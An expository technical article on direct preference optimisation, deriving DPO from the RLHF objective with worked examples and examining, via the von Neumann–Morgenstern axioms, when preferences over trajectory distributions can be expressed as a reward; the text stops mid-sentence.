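# Direct preference optimisation and preferences that no reward function can represent

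## What are preferences, rewards and policies in this debate?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements of its answers. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every response a number called a reward, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

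Both methods belong to what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference fine-tuning. It mostly shapes style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. Models now learn tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, through a separate kind of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still tends to outperform DPO and its relatives, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify and that its infrastructure costs far more.

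The dispute is theoretical. The derivation of DPO assumes that a reward lies behind people's choices, but there are coherent goals that no reward can express. Whether this is a problem for DPO depends on exactly what a reward has to explain, so we first need to define a few terms.

### Policies, trajectories and mixtures

Suppose a chatbot answers one prompt and then stops. A user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, and the chatbot can give only three responses: A, a thorough and correct set of steps; B, a short tip that mostly works; and C, a cleaning recipe that gives off poisonous fumes.

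A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For this chatbot the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole response, so one possible policy is "A with probability 70%, B with 29%, C with 1%". A trajectory is the complete record of an interaction, here the prompt together with the response that followed. The policy does not settle the trajectory alone, because the user chooses the prompt. In Lambert's general formula, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of the opening situation, the probability of every action under the policy, and the probability of every change in the environment. With a single turn there is nothing after the response, and the product shrinks to

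$$p_\pi(x,y)=\rho_0(x)\,\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\rho_0(x)$ is the probability that a user sends prompt $x$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers with $y$. The resulting list of probabilities, one for each trajectory, is the trajectory distribution. If every user asked about wine stains, it would simply be the policy's three percentages.

Longer conversations fit the same scheme. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) treat the chatbot as the agent and the user as its environment, and let the user's next message depend on the whole conversation so far.

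The mixture $\alpha P+(1-\alpha)Q$ of two trajectory distributions P and Q gives each trajectory $\alpha$ times its probability under P plus $1-\alpha$ times its probability under Q. If P is the policy above and Q always answers B, their half-and-half mixture gives A 35%, B 64.5% and C 0.5%. An operator could produce this mixture by tossing a coin before each conversation to decide which policy the user gets. The user still receives one whole response, not a blend of two texts.

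A reward assigns a number to each trajectory, and a policy's score is usually its expected reward, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each trajectory. If policy P has an expected reward of 3 and policy Q has an expected reward of 1, a mixture that follows each with probability one half has an expected reward of 2. The expected reward of a mixture is always the weighted average of its policies' expected rewards, which restricts the goals that a reward can express.

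### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions. Rafailov and colleagues count the training that produces this model as a separate phase. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) divides the generic algorithm into only two phases, reward learning and reinforcement learning.

In the reward-learning stage the model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks one. Developers then train a second network, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that its numbers agree with the picks. Agreement needs a definition, since annotators are not perfectly reliable and two of them may disagree. The usual definition comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the rewards of two responses into the probability that an annotator picks the one over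 the other:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward of $y_1$ exceeds that of $y_2$ by ln 2, about 0.69. The probability that $y_1$ is picked over $y_2$ is then $1/(1 + e^{-\ln 2}) = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3$. The odds are two to one, so the log-odds are ln 2. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds always equal the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response would not change the predictions.

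The model is demanding because the choice rates for two pairs among three responses determine the rate for the remaining pair. If an annotator picks the first response over the second two times in three, and the second over the third two times in three, the reward gaps add up to 2 ln 2, so the annotator must pick the first over the third four times in five.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a model of human choice that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In this model, an annotator has a fixed hidden utility for each response, a random error disturbs each utility at the moment of judgement, and the annotator picks the response with the higher disturbed utility. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by Bradley–Terry.

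Fitting the reward model means choosing the one under which the recorded picks are most probable. For each comparison, training computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner, and adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The loss on a comparison is about 0.41 if the model scores the winner ln 2 above the loser, and about 1.10 if it scores the winner ln 2 below.

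### From the reward to a policy

The reinforcement-learning stage searches for a policy with a high expected reward, but on a leash. The objective that Rafailov and colleagues give is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. For one prompt, the KL divergence is

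$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and training averages it over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. It becomes infinite if the new policy ever gives a response that the reference policy never would.

The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two responses whose rewards are ln 2 and 0. Moving to a 90–10 split in favour of the better one raises the expected reward by about 0.28 and produces a divergence of about 0.37. The move makes the objective worse when β is 1, because the penalty exceeds the gain, but improves it when β is 0.1, because the penalty is then only about 0.04.

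Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and without the penalty the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert explains the first reason by describing the reward as at best a proxy for what people want, and optimisation tends to exploit the places where a proxy is wrong.

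The sources differ on what the reward is supposed to be. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes it as an unknown function that the annotator uses. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the fitted utility as a surrogate and say researchers tacitly assume that it leads to the same best policy as the true reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider the existence of an underlying reward an unrealistic assumption that is hard to verify.

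### Three things called "preference"

Part of the difficulty is that the literature uses one word for three different objects.

Colaço Carr and colleagues define preferences as a ranking of trajectory distributions by whether one is at least as good as another. Because the ranking compares whole patterns of behaviour, including mixtures, it covers attitudes to risk. It does not include choice probabilities, whereas in the Bradley–Terry formula a preference is a choice probability, the chance that a given annotator picks one response over another. Claims about what "people" prefer often refer to the response that more than half of a group favours.

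Neither a ranking nor a set of choice probabilities determines the other. In the wine stain example, two annotators, Ann and Ben, might choose between single responses according to Bradley–Terry with the same scores: ln 2 for A, 0 for B and −5 for the poisonous C. Both would pick A over B two times in three and almost never pick C, so no number of these comparisons could distinguish Ann from Ben. They could still disagree about how to rank a risky policy that gives A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time against a safe policy that always gives B. Ann ranks the risky policy higher because she goes by expected score, which is about 0.64 for the risky policy and 0 for the safe one. Ben ranks it lower because he accepts no chance of poisoning anyone. His attitude resembles a case of "unacceptable risk" that Colaço Carr and colleagues construct.

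Conversely, a reward function can represent someone's ranking of policies even when no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces their choices between responses. For example, Clara ranks all policies by expected reward, with 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. When she compares two responses, she picks the better one 90% of the time, however large the gap in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, nine-to-one odds for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 81 to one for A over C, so Clara would have to pick A over C about 98.8% of the time instead of 90%.

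Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each individual's choice probabilities fit a consistent ranking. Suppose three annotators judge a concise, a friendly and a detailed answer. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers friendly, then detailed, then concise, and the third prefers detailed, then concise, then friendly. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with nine-to-one odds of choosing an answer over the one ranked just below it. Two of the three favour concise over friendly, two favour friendly over detailed, and two favour detailed over concise, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, from eighteenth-century voting theory.

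The circle remains after averaging the three annotators' choice probabilities. Each answer beats the next about 60% of the time, and this figure approaches 2/3 as the annotators become more certain. Dong and colleagues use a circle in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3 to show that no reward fits, because the log-odds around it add up to 3 ln 2, while the reward differences around any circle add up to zero.

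A ranking of policies can also contradict the majority when the majority's preferences don't form a circle. Suppose ten people use a chatbot that can give one of two answers. Six value the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, while the other four value the first at 0 and the second at 3. The majority favours the first answer by six to four. A developer who ranks policies by average value to users will put "always give the second" above "always give the first", by 1.2 to 0.6. The developer has to assume one person's units are comparable with another's. Lambert notes that some theorists respond to the impossibility results about combining preferences by making an assumption of this kind.

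The pooled record of picks is not a majority vote either. If the same ten people choose by Bradley–Terry with those values as scores, a user drawn at random picks the first answer only 46% of the time, because the six who prefer it have weaker preferences than the four who don't. In Dong and colleagues' account of RLHF, the reward model has to fit this pooled rate.

In the usual procedure, annotators compare individual responses and never rank whole policies. Lambert reports that even when annotators can mark how much better one response is, developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. RLHF uses the reward to get from these choices to a ranking of policies. In the reward-learning stage, differences in reward explain the annotators' choices, and in the next stage, expected reward minus the penalty ranks the policies. DPO also trains a policy from comparisons,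 but without a separate reward model. This raises the question of whether a method that fits no reward model still needs a reward to exist.

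## How can direct preference optimisation skip fitting a reward model?

For the RLHF objective, an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward. The formula can also be inverted to give a reward for which a given policy is best. DPO uses this inverse to write the reward model's loss in terms of the policy, so training on pairwise comparisons produces the policy directly. Lambert splits the derivation at the same point, first finding the best policy for a reward and then working out how to reach it from the comparisons.

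Suppose the wine-stain chatbot's response C is now a harmless but useless tip instead of the poisonous recipe, and the rewards of A, B and C are ln 4, ln 2 and 0 (about 1.39, 0.69 and 0). The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and β is 1.

### From a reward to its best policy

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

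Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, everything then fits under one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one and so are not probabilities. Their sum is the partition function,

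$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and dividing each term by it gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

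In the example the three terms are 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3. They add up to 7/3, so the best policy gives A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. Its expected reward minus the penalty is ln(7/3), about 0.85. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.69, and always answering A scores only 0.29 because the penalty is ln 3. A smaller β moves the best policy further from the reference. At 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it would answer A 99.9% of the time.

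Developers cannot apply the formula directly to a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ without computing the sum.

### From comparisons to the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

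$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it now stands in a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

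In the example, the log-ratios of A, B and C are ln(12/7), ln(6/7) and ln(3/7), or about 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85. Each is ln(7/3) below the corresponding reward, so the gaps between the log-ratios equal the gaps between the rewards. Both therefore give the same choice probabilities, which are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 4/5 for A over C.

DPO now puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The score

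$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the policy's implicit reward. Putting it into the ordinary loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator picked, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and the average runs over the recorded comparisons. Evaluating the loss on one comparison takes four numbers, the probabilities of both responses under both models. The model never has to generate text during training, which is why Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as turning alignment into a supervised learning problem.

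The choice probabilities are enough to determine the policy without knowing the rewards. A beats B two times in three, so the odds are two to one. With β at 1 and a uniform reference, the policy must therefore make A twice as likely as B. By the same reasoning, B must be twice as likely as C. The probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 and add up to one, so they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The remaining comparison, A against C, has odds of four to one, which agrees with this result.

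Minimising the loss gives the same policy. If annotators judge each of the three pairs equally often, the average loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.591 at this policy. It can't fall further because the annotators' choices are partly random. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum for a given table of choice probabilities exists and is unique if the sampling procedure and the reference policy both give every response a positive probability.

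For rankings of more than two responses, Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. Each pick depends only on reward differences, so the partition function cancels again. In the example, the chance of the ranking A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or 8/21.

The recovered policy reflects the reference as well as the comparisons. Suppose the reference gives A 10%, B 30% and C 60%, while the rewards stay the same. Multiplying these by 4, 2 and 1 and normalising gives 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The policy gives A less often than B, although people prefer A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from cases like this that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy gives the responses people prefer more often. Otherwise, they conclude, the two methods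 optimise different objectives.

Yang and colleagues are right that the best policy can favour the worse response. Their condition for this is that the reference must lean towards that response by at least the reward gap divided by β. But the derivation never uses this condition. RLHF with the same reward, reference and β also ends at 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, and one of their equations gives this optimum for RLHF. The problem they describe comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Lowering β to 0.5 would raise A to 47% and reduce B to 35%.

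### What a training step does

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The difference at the end pushes the log-probability of the winner up and that of the loser down. The factor σ in front of it weights each comparison by the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong outcome. For example, the weight is 0.1 if they give the winner a 90% probability of being preferred, and 0.9 if they give it 10%. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of one half.

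The weights also explain where training stops. When the policy in the example reaches 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, A still wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, each with a weight of 1/3. B wins the other third, each with a weight of 2/3. The opposing pushes are 2/9 each, so they cancel out. The same happens for the other two pairs.

Without the weights, training would keep raising the probability of the more frequent winner relative to the loser indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tested an unweighted method that only raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers. On summarisation prompts, the trained model produced nonsense, including one summary that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

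DPO raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, but both can fall. In the example, B beats C two times in three, yet its probability drops from 1/3 to 2/7 because A gains so much. In practice, the probability of the winning responses often falls during training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains this by averaging the implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference policy. The average equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so it starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy departs from the reference. In the example, it ends at about −0.15. Developers often build the reference policy by training a model on the winning responses alone. The average is then taken roughly over winners, so their log-probabilities have to fall on average. The probability they lose goes to responses outside the data, which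 may be better or worse.

### Which rewards share a policy

Comparisons do not determine the reward completely, since adding the same number to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The best policy stays the same too, because every term in its formula grows by the same factor and the partition function grows with them. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt:

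$$r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x).$$

The offset can vary from prompt to prompt because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. It could be 100 for the wine-stain question and −3 for a request for a poem.

For a fixed reference policy and a fixed β, each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one best policy, and no two classes share the same one. Equivalent rewards have the same best policy because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ cancels in the formula. Conversely, any reward with the best policy $\pi^*$ equals the implicit reward of $\pi^*$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. That term depends only on the prompt, so all rewards with the same best policy are equivalent.

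The implicit reward is the member of the class whose partition function equals one. In the example, its values are 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85. Their exponentials are 12/7, 6/7 and 3/7, which average to one under the uniform reference. No other member does this, because adding a nonzero offset changes the average. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO loses no generality by working with policies. For any reward a Bradley–Terry reward model might learn, some policy has an equivalent implicit reward, as long as β is positive and the reference gives every response a positive probability.

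The scale of the reward does affect the best policy. Doubling the rewards to ln 16, ln 4 and 0 does not change how expected reward ranks policies, but A now beats B four times in five instead of two times in three, and the best policy shifts to 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. Under Bradley–Terry, the scale measures how consistently annotators pick the better response. When they are more consistent, DPO puts more probability on the response with the highest reward.

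### Tokens and conversations

So far a whole response has counted as one action. But a language model generates one token at a time, and the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF usually works at that level. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) derive DPO again with each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Each token can have its own reward, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the total rewards of the two responses.

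The derivation needs one more quantity, the value $V^*(s)$ of a state $s$. This is the highest expected total of future rewards, minus future penalties, that any policy can achieve from there. If token $a$ takes the model from state $s$ to state $s'$, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

The log-ratio of a token is thus its reward plus the change in value it brings. Adding these equations over a response cancels every intermediate value, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the final token is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt, so this value cancels when they are compared, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token log-ratios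 add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, and the loss is the same as before.

Suppose A and B in the example begin with the same token, C begins with a different one, and a second token decides between A and B. The reward comes only at the end of the response. The reference gives the shared token a probability of 2/3, and the best policy raises this to 6/7 because the token leads towards the two better responses. The token's implicit reward is therefore ln(9/7), about 0.25, although its actual reward is zero. The probability of the token that completes A then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives that token an implicit reward of ln(4/3), about 0.29. The two add up to 0.54, the implicit reward of A.

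Rafailov and colleagues checked whether a trained model divides credit sensibly in this way. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards identified the erroneous tokens, while the other tokens kept similar values. This is only an illustration, and the researchers call for larger studies. Comparisons of whole responses constrain only the total rewards, so many ways of dividing the reward among tokens would explain the same data.

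Conversations are harder to handle because the model writes only part of the text. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) train models to solve mathematical problems by writing code and reading the interpreter's output. Their version of the loss leaves out the interpreter's tokens, which the policy did not generate. The values still cancel if the same code always produces the same output.

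A human user's reply is uncertain, so the log-ratio contains the expected value of the next state. The difference between this and the value of the state that actually follows stays in the sum. A conversation may go better because the user happened to volunteer a helpful detail, but the simple DPO loss would credit the chatbot's words.

The form of the penalty also matters. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the penalty on the policy with one on how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action. This leaves a normalising constant at every step, and the constants do not cancel directly when the two conversations being compared differ in length. The method reweights the steps so that they cancel.

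### What the derivation assumes

For a single response, the argument that DPO finds the best policy rests on four assumptions.

1. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Clara violates this assumption, with her 90% rate for every pair, even though she ranks policies by expected reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, note that it also rules out cyclic preferences.

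2. The goal is to maximise expected reward minus a KL penalty. Ann and Ben make the same choices between single responses, so DPO would train the same policy for both. With their original scores, a uniform reference and β at 1, this policy gives the poisonous recipe about 0.2% of the time, which is too often for Ben.

3. The policy class is flexible enough. The formula for $\pi^*$ comes from a search over all possible policies, whereas a neural network with a fixed design can represent only some of them. If $\pi^*$ is not among them, the equivalence with RLHF can fail.

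4. The data cover the relevant responses, and the reference gives each of them a positive probability. Suppose annotators in the example compare only A and B. The loss then fixes the ratio of A to B at two to one and leaves C free. A policy that gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97% has the same loss as the best policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without coverage of every response that any policy might give.

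The amount of data also matters for coverage. If annotators judge a pair only once, the recorded winner has won every comparison, and training a sufficiently flexible policy can keep lowering the loss on that pair by widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards without limit. The KL penalty does not prevent this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO enforces the penalty only at the optimal solution, not during training.

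Raheja and Pochhi also identify two approximations in RLHF. RLHF replaces pairwise comparisons with a number for each response, and it relies on a learned reward model to score responses that the annotators never saw. In their account, DPO skips fitting the reward model but still uses a number for each response. Any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy has an implicit reward, whatever comparisons it was trained on. A trained policy's implicit reward is therefore no evidence that the annotators' choices were based on a reward.

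## When can a preference over trajectory distributions be written as a reward?

We can state a goal as a ranking of trajectory distributions, then ask what conditions the ranking must meet for some reward to reproduce it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this question for gambles in the 1940s, and Colaço Carr and colleagues apply their answer to learning from comparisons.

### The Direct Preference Process

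Colaço Carr and colleagues call their framework the Direct Preference Process. It starts with a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions and a horizon T, the number of actions in one interaction. For a chatbot, the observations are the messages a user might send and the actions are the messages the model might send back. A history is the record of an interaction so far, such as $(o_0,a_0,o_1)$ for a user's first message, the model's reply and the user's next message. A trajectory is a history that contains all T actions, and Ω is the set of all trajectories. In the single-turn case, T is 1 and the observation after the response can be a blank that marks the end.

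The environment sets the probability of the first observation and of each later one. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The Direct Preference Process drops this assumption, so both the environment and the policy can respond to the whole conversation. For example, a user may give up after the third evasive reply.

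The last part of the setup is a single preference relation ⪯ on trajectory distributions, where $P\preceq Q$ means that Q is at least as good as P. If $P\preceq Q$ but not $Q\preceq P$, Q is strictly better, written $P\prec Q$. If both hold, the two are equally good, written $P\sim Q$. A policy is optimal if no other policy leads to a strictly better distribution from any history that can occur.

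The preference relation covers every distribution over Ω, including those that no policy could produce in the given environment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also defines goals without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can reach. The framework does not explain how to find out what the relation is, although the relation compares infinitely many pairs of distributions.

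A reward r assigns a number to each history, and it expresses the relation if, for every pair P and Q,

$$P\preceq Q\iff \mathbb E_P\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(H_t)\Big]\le \mathbb E_Q\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(H_t)\Big],$$

where $H_t$ is the history after t actions. There is no KL penalty here.

The condition is demanding because it applies to every pair. A reward that only makes the right policy optimal is easy to find. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for all others makes the policy optimal. But such a reward is a poor guide to how bad the other policies are.

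### The axioms

Totality means that any two distributions can be compared:

$$P\preceq Q\quad\text{or}\quad Q\preceq P.$$

The verdict may be a tie. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a tie from having no preference at all, as someone might when weighing justice against mercy. Transitivity means that

$$P\preceq Q\ \text{ and }\ Q\preceq M\ \implies\ P\preceq M,$$

which rules out circles such as the majority's preferences among concise, friendly and detailed answers. A relation with both properties sorts all trajectory distributions from worst to best, with ties allowed.

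The other properties concern mixtures. Consistency says that if $P\preceq Q$, then for every third distribution M and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha P+(1-\alpha)M\ \preceq\ \alpha Q+(1-\alpha)M.$$

Convexity says that the implication also runs backwards:

$$P\preceq Q\iff \alpha P+(1-\alpha)M\ \preceq\ \alpha Q+(1-\alpha)M.$$

Economists call this convexity condition the independence axiom. It is unrelated to the convexity of a loss function. Suppose someone prefers response A to response B for the wine stain. Under this condition, they must also prefer a policy that gives A 1% of the time and a third response, C, the other 99% to one that gives B 1% of the time and C the other 99%.

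Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining a coin that decides between M and whichever of P and Q is chosen. The coin has already been tossed, but the result is hidden. The choice between P and Q matters only if the coin did not select M, so the preference between the two mixtures should match the preference between P and Q, whatever M is and however the coin is weighted. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) compare the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since the part that both mixtures share drops out.

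Consistency is weaker than convexity only in that it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie. Under both conditions, mixing can't reverse a strict preference or turn a tie into a strict preference.

Interpolation, which economists call continuity, says that if $P\preceq Q\preceq M$, there is some α from 0 to 1 with

$$\alpha P+(1-\alpha)M\sim Q.$$

One requirement is that whenever a distribution ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one. This can be a strong requirement. Ann's scores for the three wine-stain responses meet it: she ranks always giving the short tip level with a policy that gives the thorough answer about 88% of the time and the poisonous recipe about 12% of the time. No such mixture exists for Ben, because he accepts no chance of poisoning anyone.

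### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

By the theorem, a preference relation in a Direct Preference Process can be expressed by a reward on histories if and only if it is total, transitive, convex and interpolating.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a reward expresses the relation. The relation then orders distributions by their expected rewards, which are real numbers, so it is total and transitive. A mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of its components' expected rewards, so mixing P and Q with the same M multiplies both expected rewards by α and adds the same amount to each. This preserves their order, which gives convexity. For interpolation, let p, q and m be the expected rewards of P, Q and M, with p ≤ q ≤ m. If p < m, then mixing P and M with weight $\alpha=(m-q)/(m-p)$ on P gives a distribution that ties with Q. If p = m, all three distributions tie and any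 α works.

Proving the other direction requires constructing a reward from comparisons alone. In the version of the wine-stain example where C is a useless but harmless tip, suppose that Dana, a developer, has a preference relation that satisfies all four axioms. She ranks always giving A above always giving B, and always giving B above always giving C. This ranking does not show how close B is to A, so Dana has to compare gambles to find out.

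She first compares always giving B with a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time, and prefers B. She still prefers B when the chance of A rises to 75%, but at 87.5% she prefers the gamble. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that calibrates outcomes by a search of this kind, halving the remaining interval with each comparison. Seven comparisons narrow the break-even point down to an interval of less than one percentage point. Interpolation guarantees that there is a break-even point to find. Suppose Dana's is 80%, so that

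$$B\sim 0.8\,A+0.2\,C.$$

The break-even point is unique because a higher chance of A is always better. Suppose one gamble gives A 80% of the time and C 20%, and another gives A 70% and C 30%. Both include a 70% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, and they differ only in the remaining 10%, which goes to A in the first and C in the second. By convexity, the shared 90% doesn't affect which gamble is preferred, so the first is better because A is better than C.

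Now set the reward of each trajectory equal to its break-even chance of the best one. A gets 1, B gets 0.8 and C gets 0. We need to check that the average of these numbers ranks every policy as Dana does. Consider two of them:

| | A | B | C | After replacing B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 20% | 30% | A 66%, C 34% | 0.66 |
| Q | 10% | 75% | 15% | A 70%, C 30% | 0.70 |

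By convexity, Dana can replace B with its break-even gamble inside any mixture without making the mixture better or worse. In Q, the 75% chance of B becomes a 60% chance of A and a 15% chance of C, which brings A to 70% and C to 30%. In P, the 20% chance of B becomes a 16% chance of A and a 4% chance of C, which brings A to 66% and C to 34%. Both policies are then gambles between A and C, and the one with the higher chance of A is better, so by transitivity Dana must rank Q above P. Each policy's chance of A after the replacement equals its expected reward before it, so expected reward gives the right order.

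The same argument works for any finite set of trajectories Ω. Totality and transitivity ensure that Ω has a best and a worst member, and Dana calibrates every other trajectory against those two. If the best and the worst tie, then all trajectories tie and a constant reward expresses the relation. The simplest way to turn the resulting number for each trajectory into a reward on histories is to give the full number as reward at the end of the trajectory and zero before then.

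Interpolation puts every trajectory on a single scale between the best and the worst. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that expected utilities still represent the relation without interpolation if the other three axioms hold, but each outcome then needs a list of numbers, which Shakerinava and colleagues describe as compared from the first entry to the last. Convexity justifies taking averages. Without it, every trajectory distribution may still have a score, but that score will not be an average of scores for single trajectories. A goal can therefore have a numerical measure of performance even though no reward expresses it.

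### How much of the reward is fixed

Dana's numbers came from setting the best trajectory to 1 and the worst to 0. Those two choices were arbitrary, but once they are made the break-even points determine everything else. Suppose another reward v expresses the same relation. It must also give a tie between B and the 80–20 gamble, so v(B) = 0.8 v(A) + 0.2 v(C). In general, if u is the break-even reward, every trajectory ω satisfies

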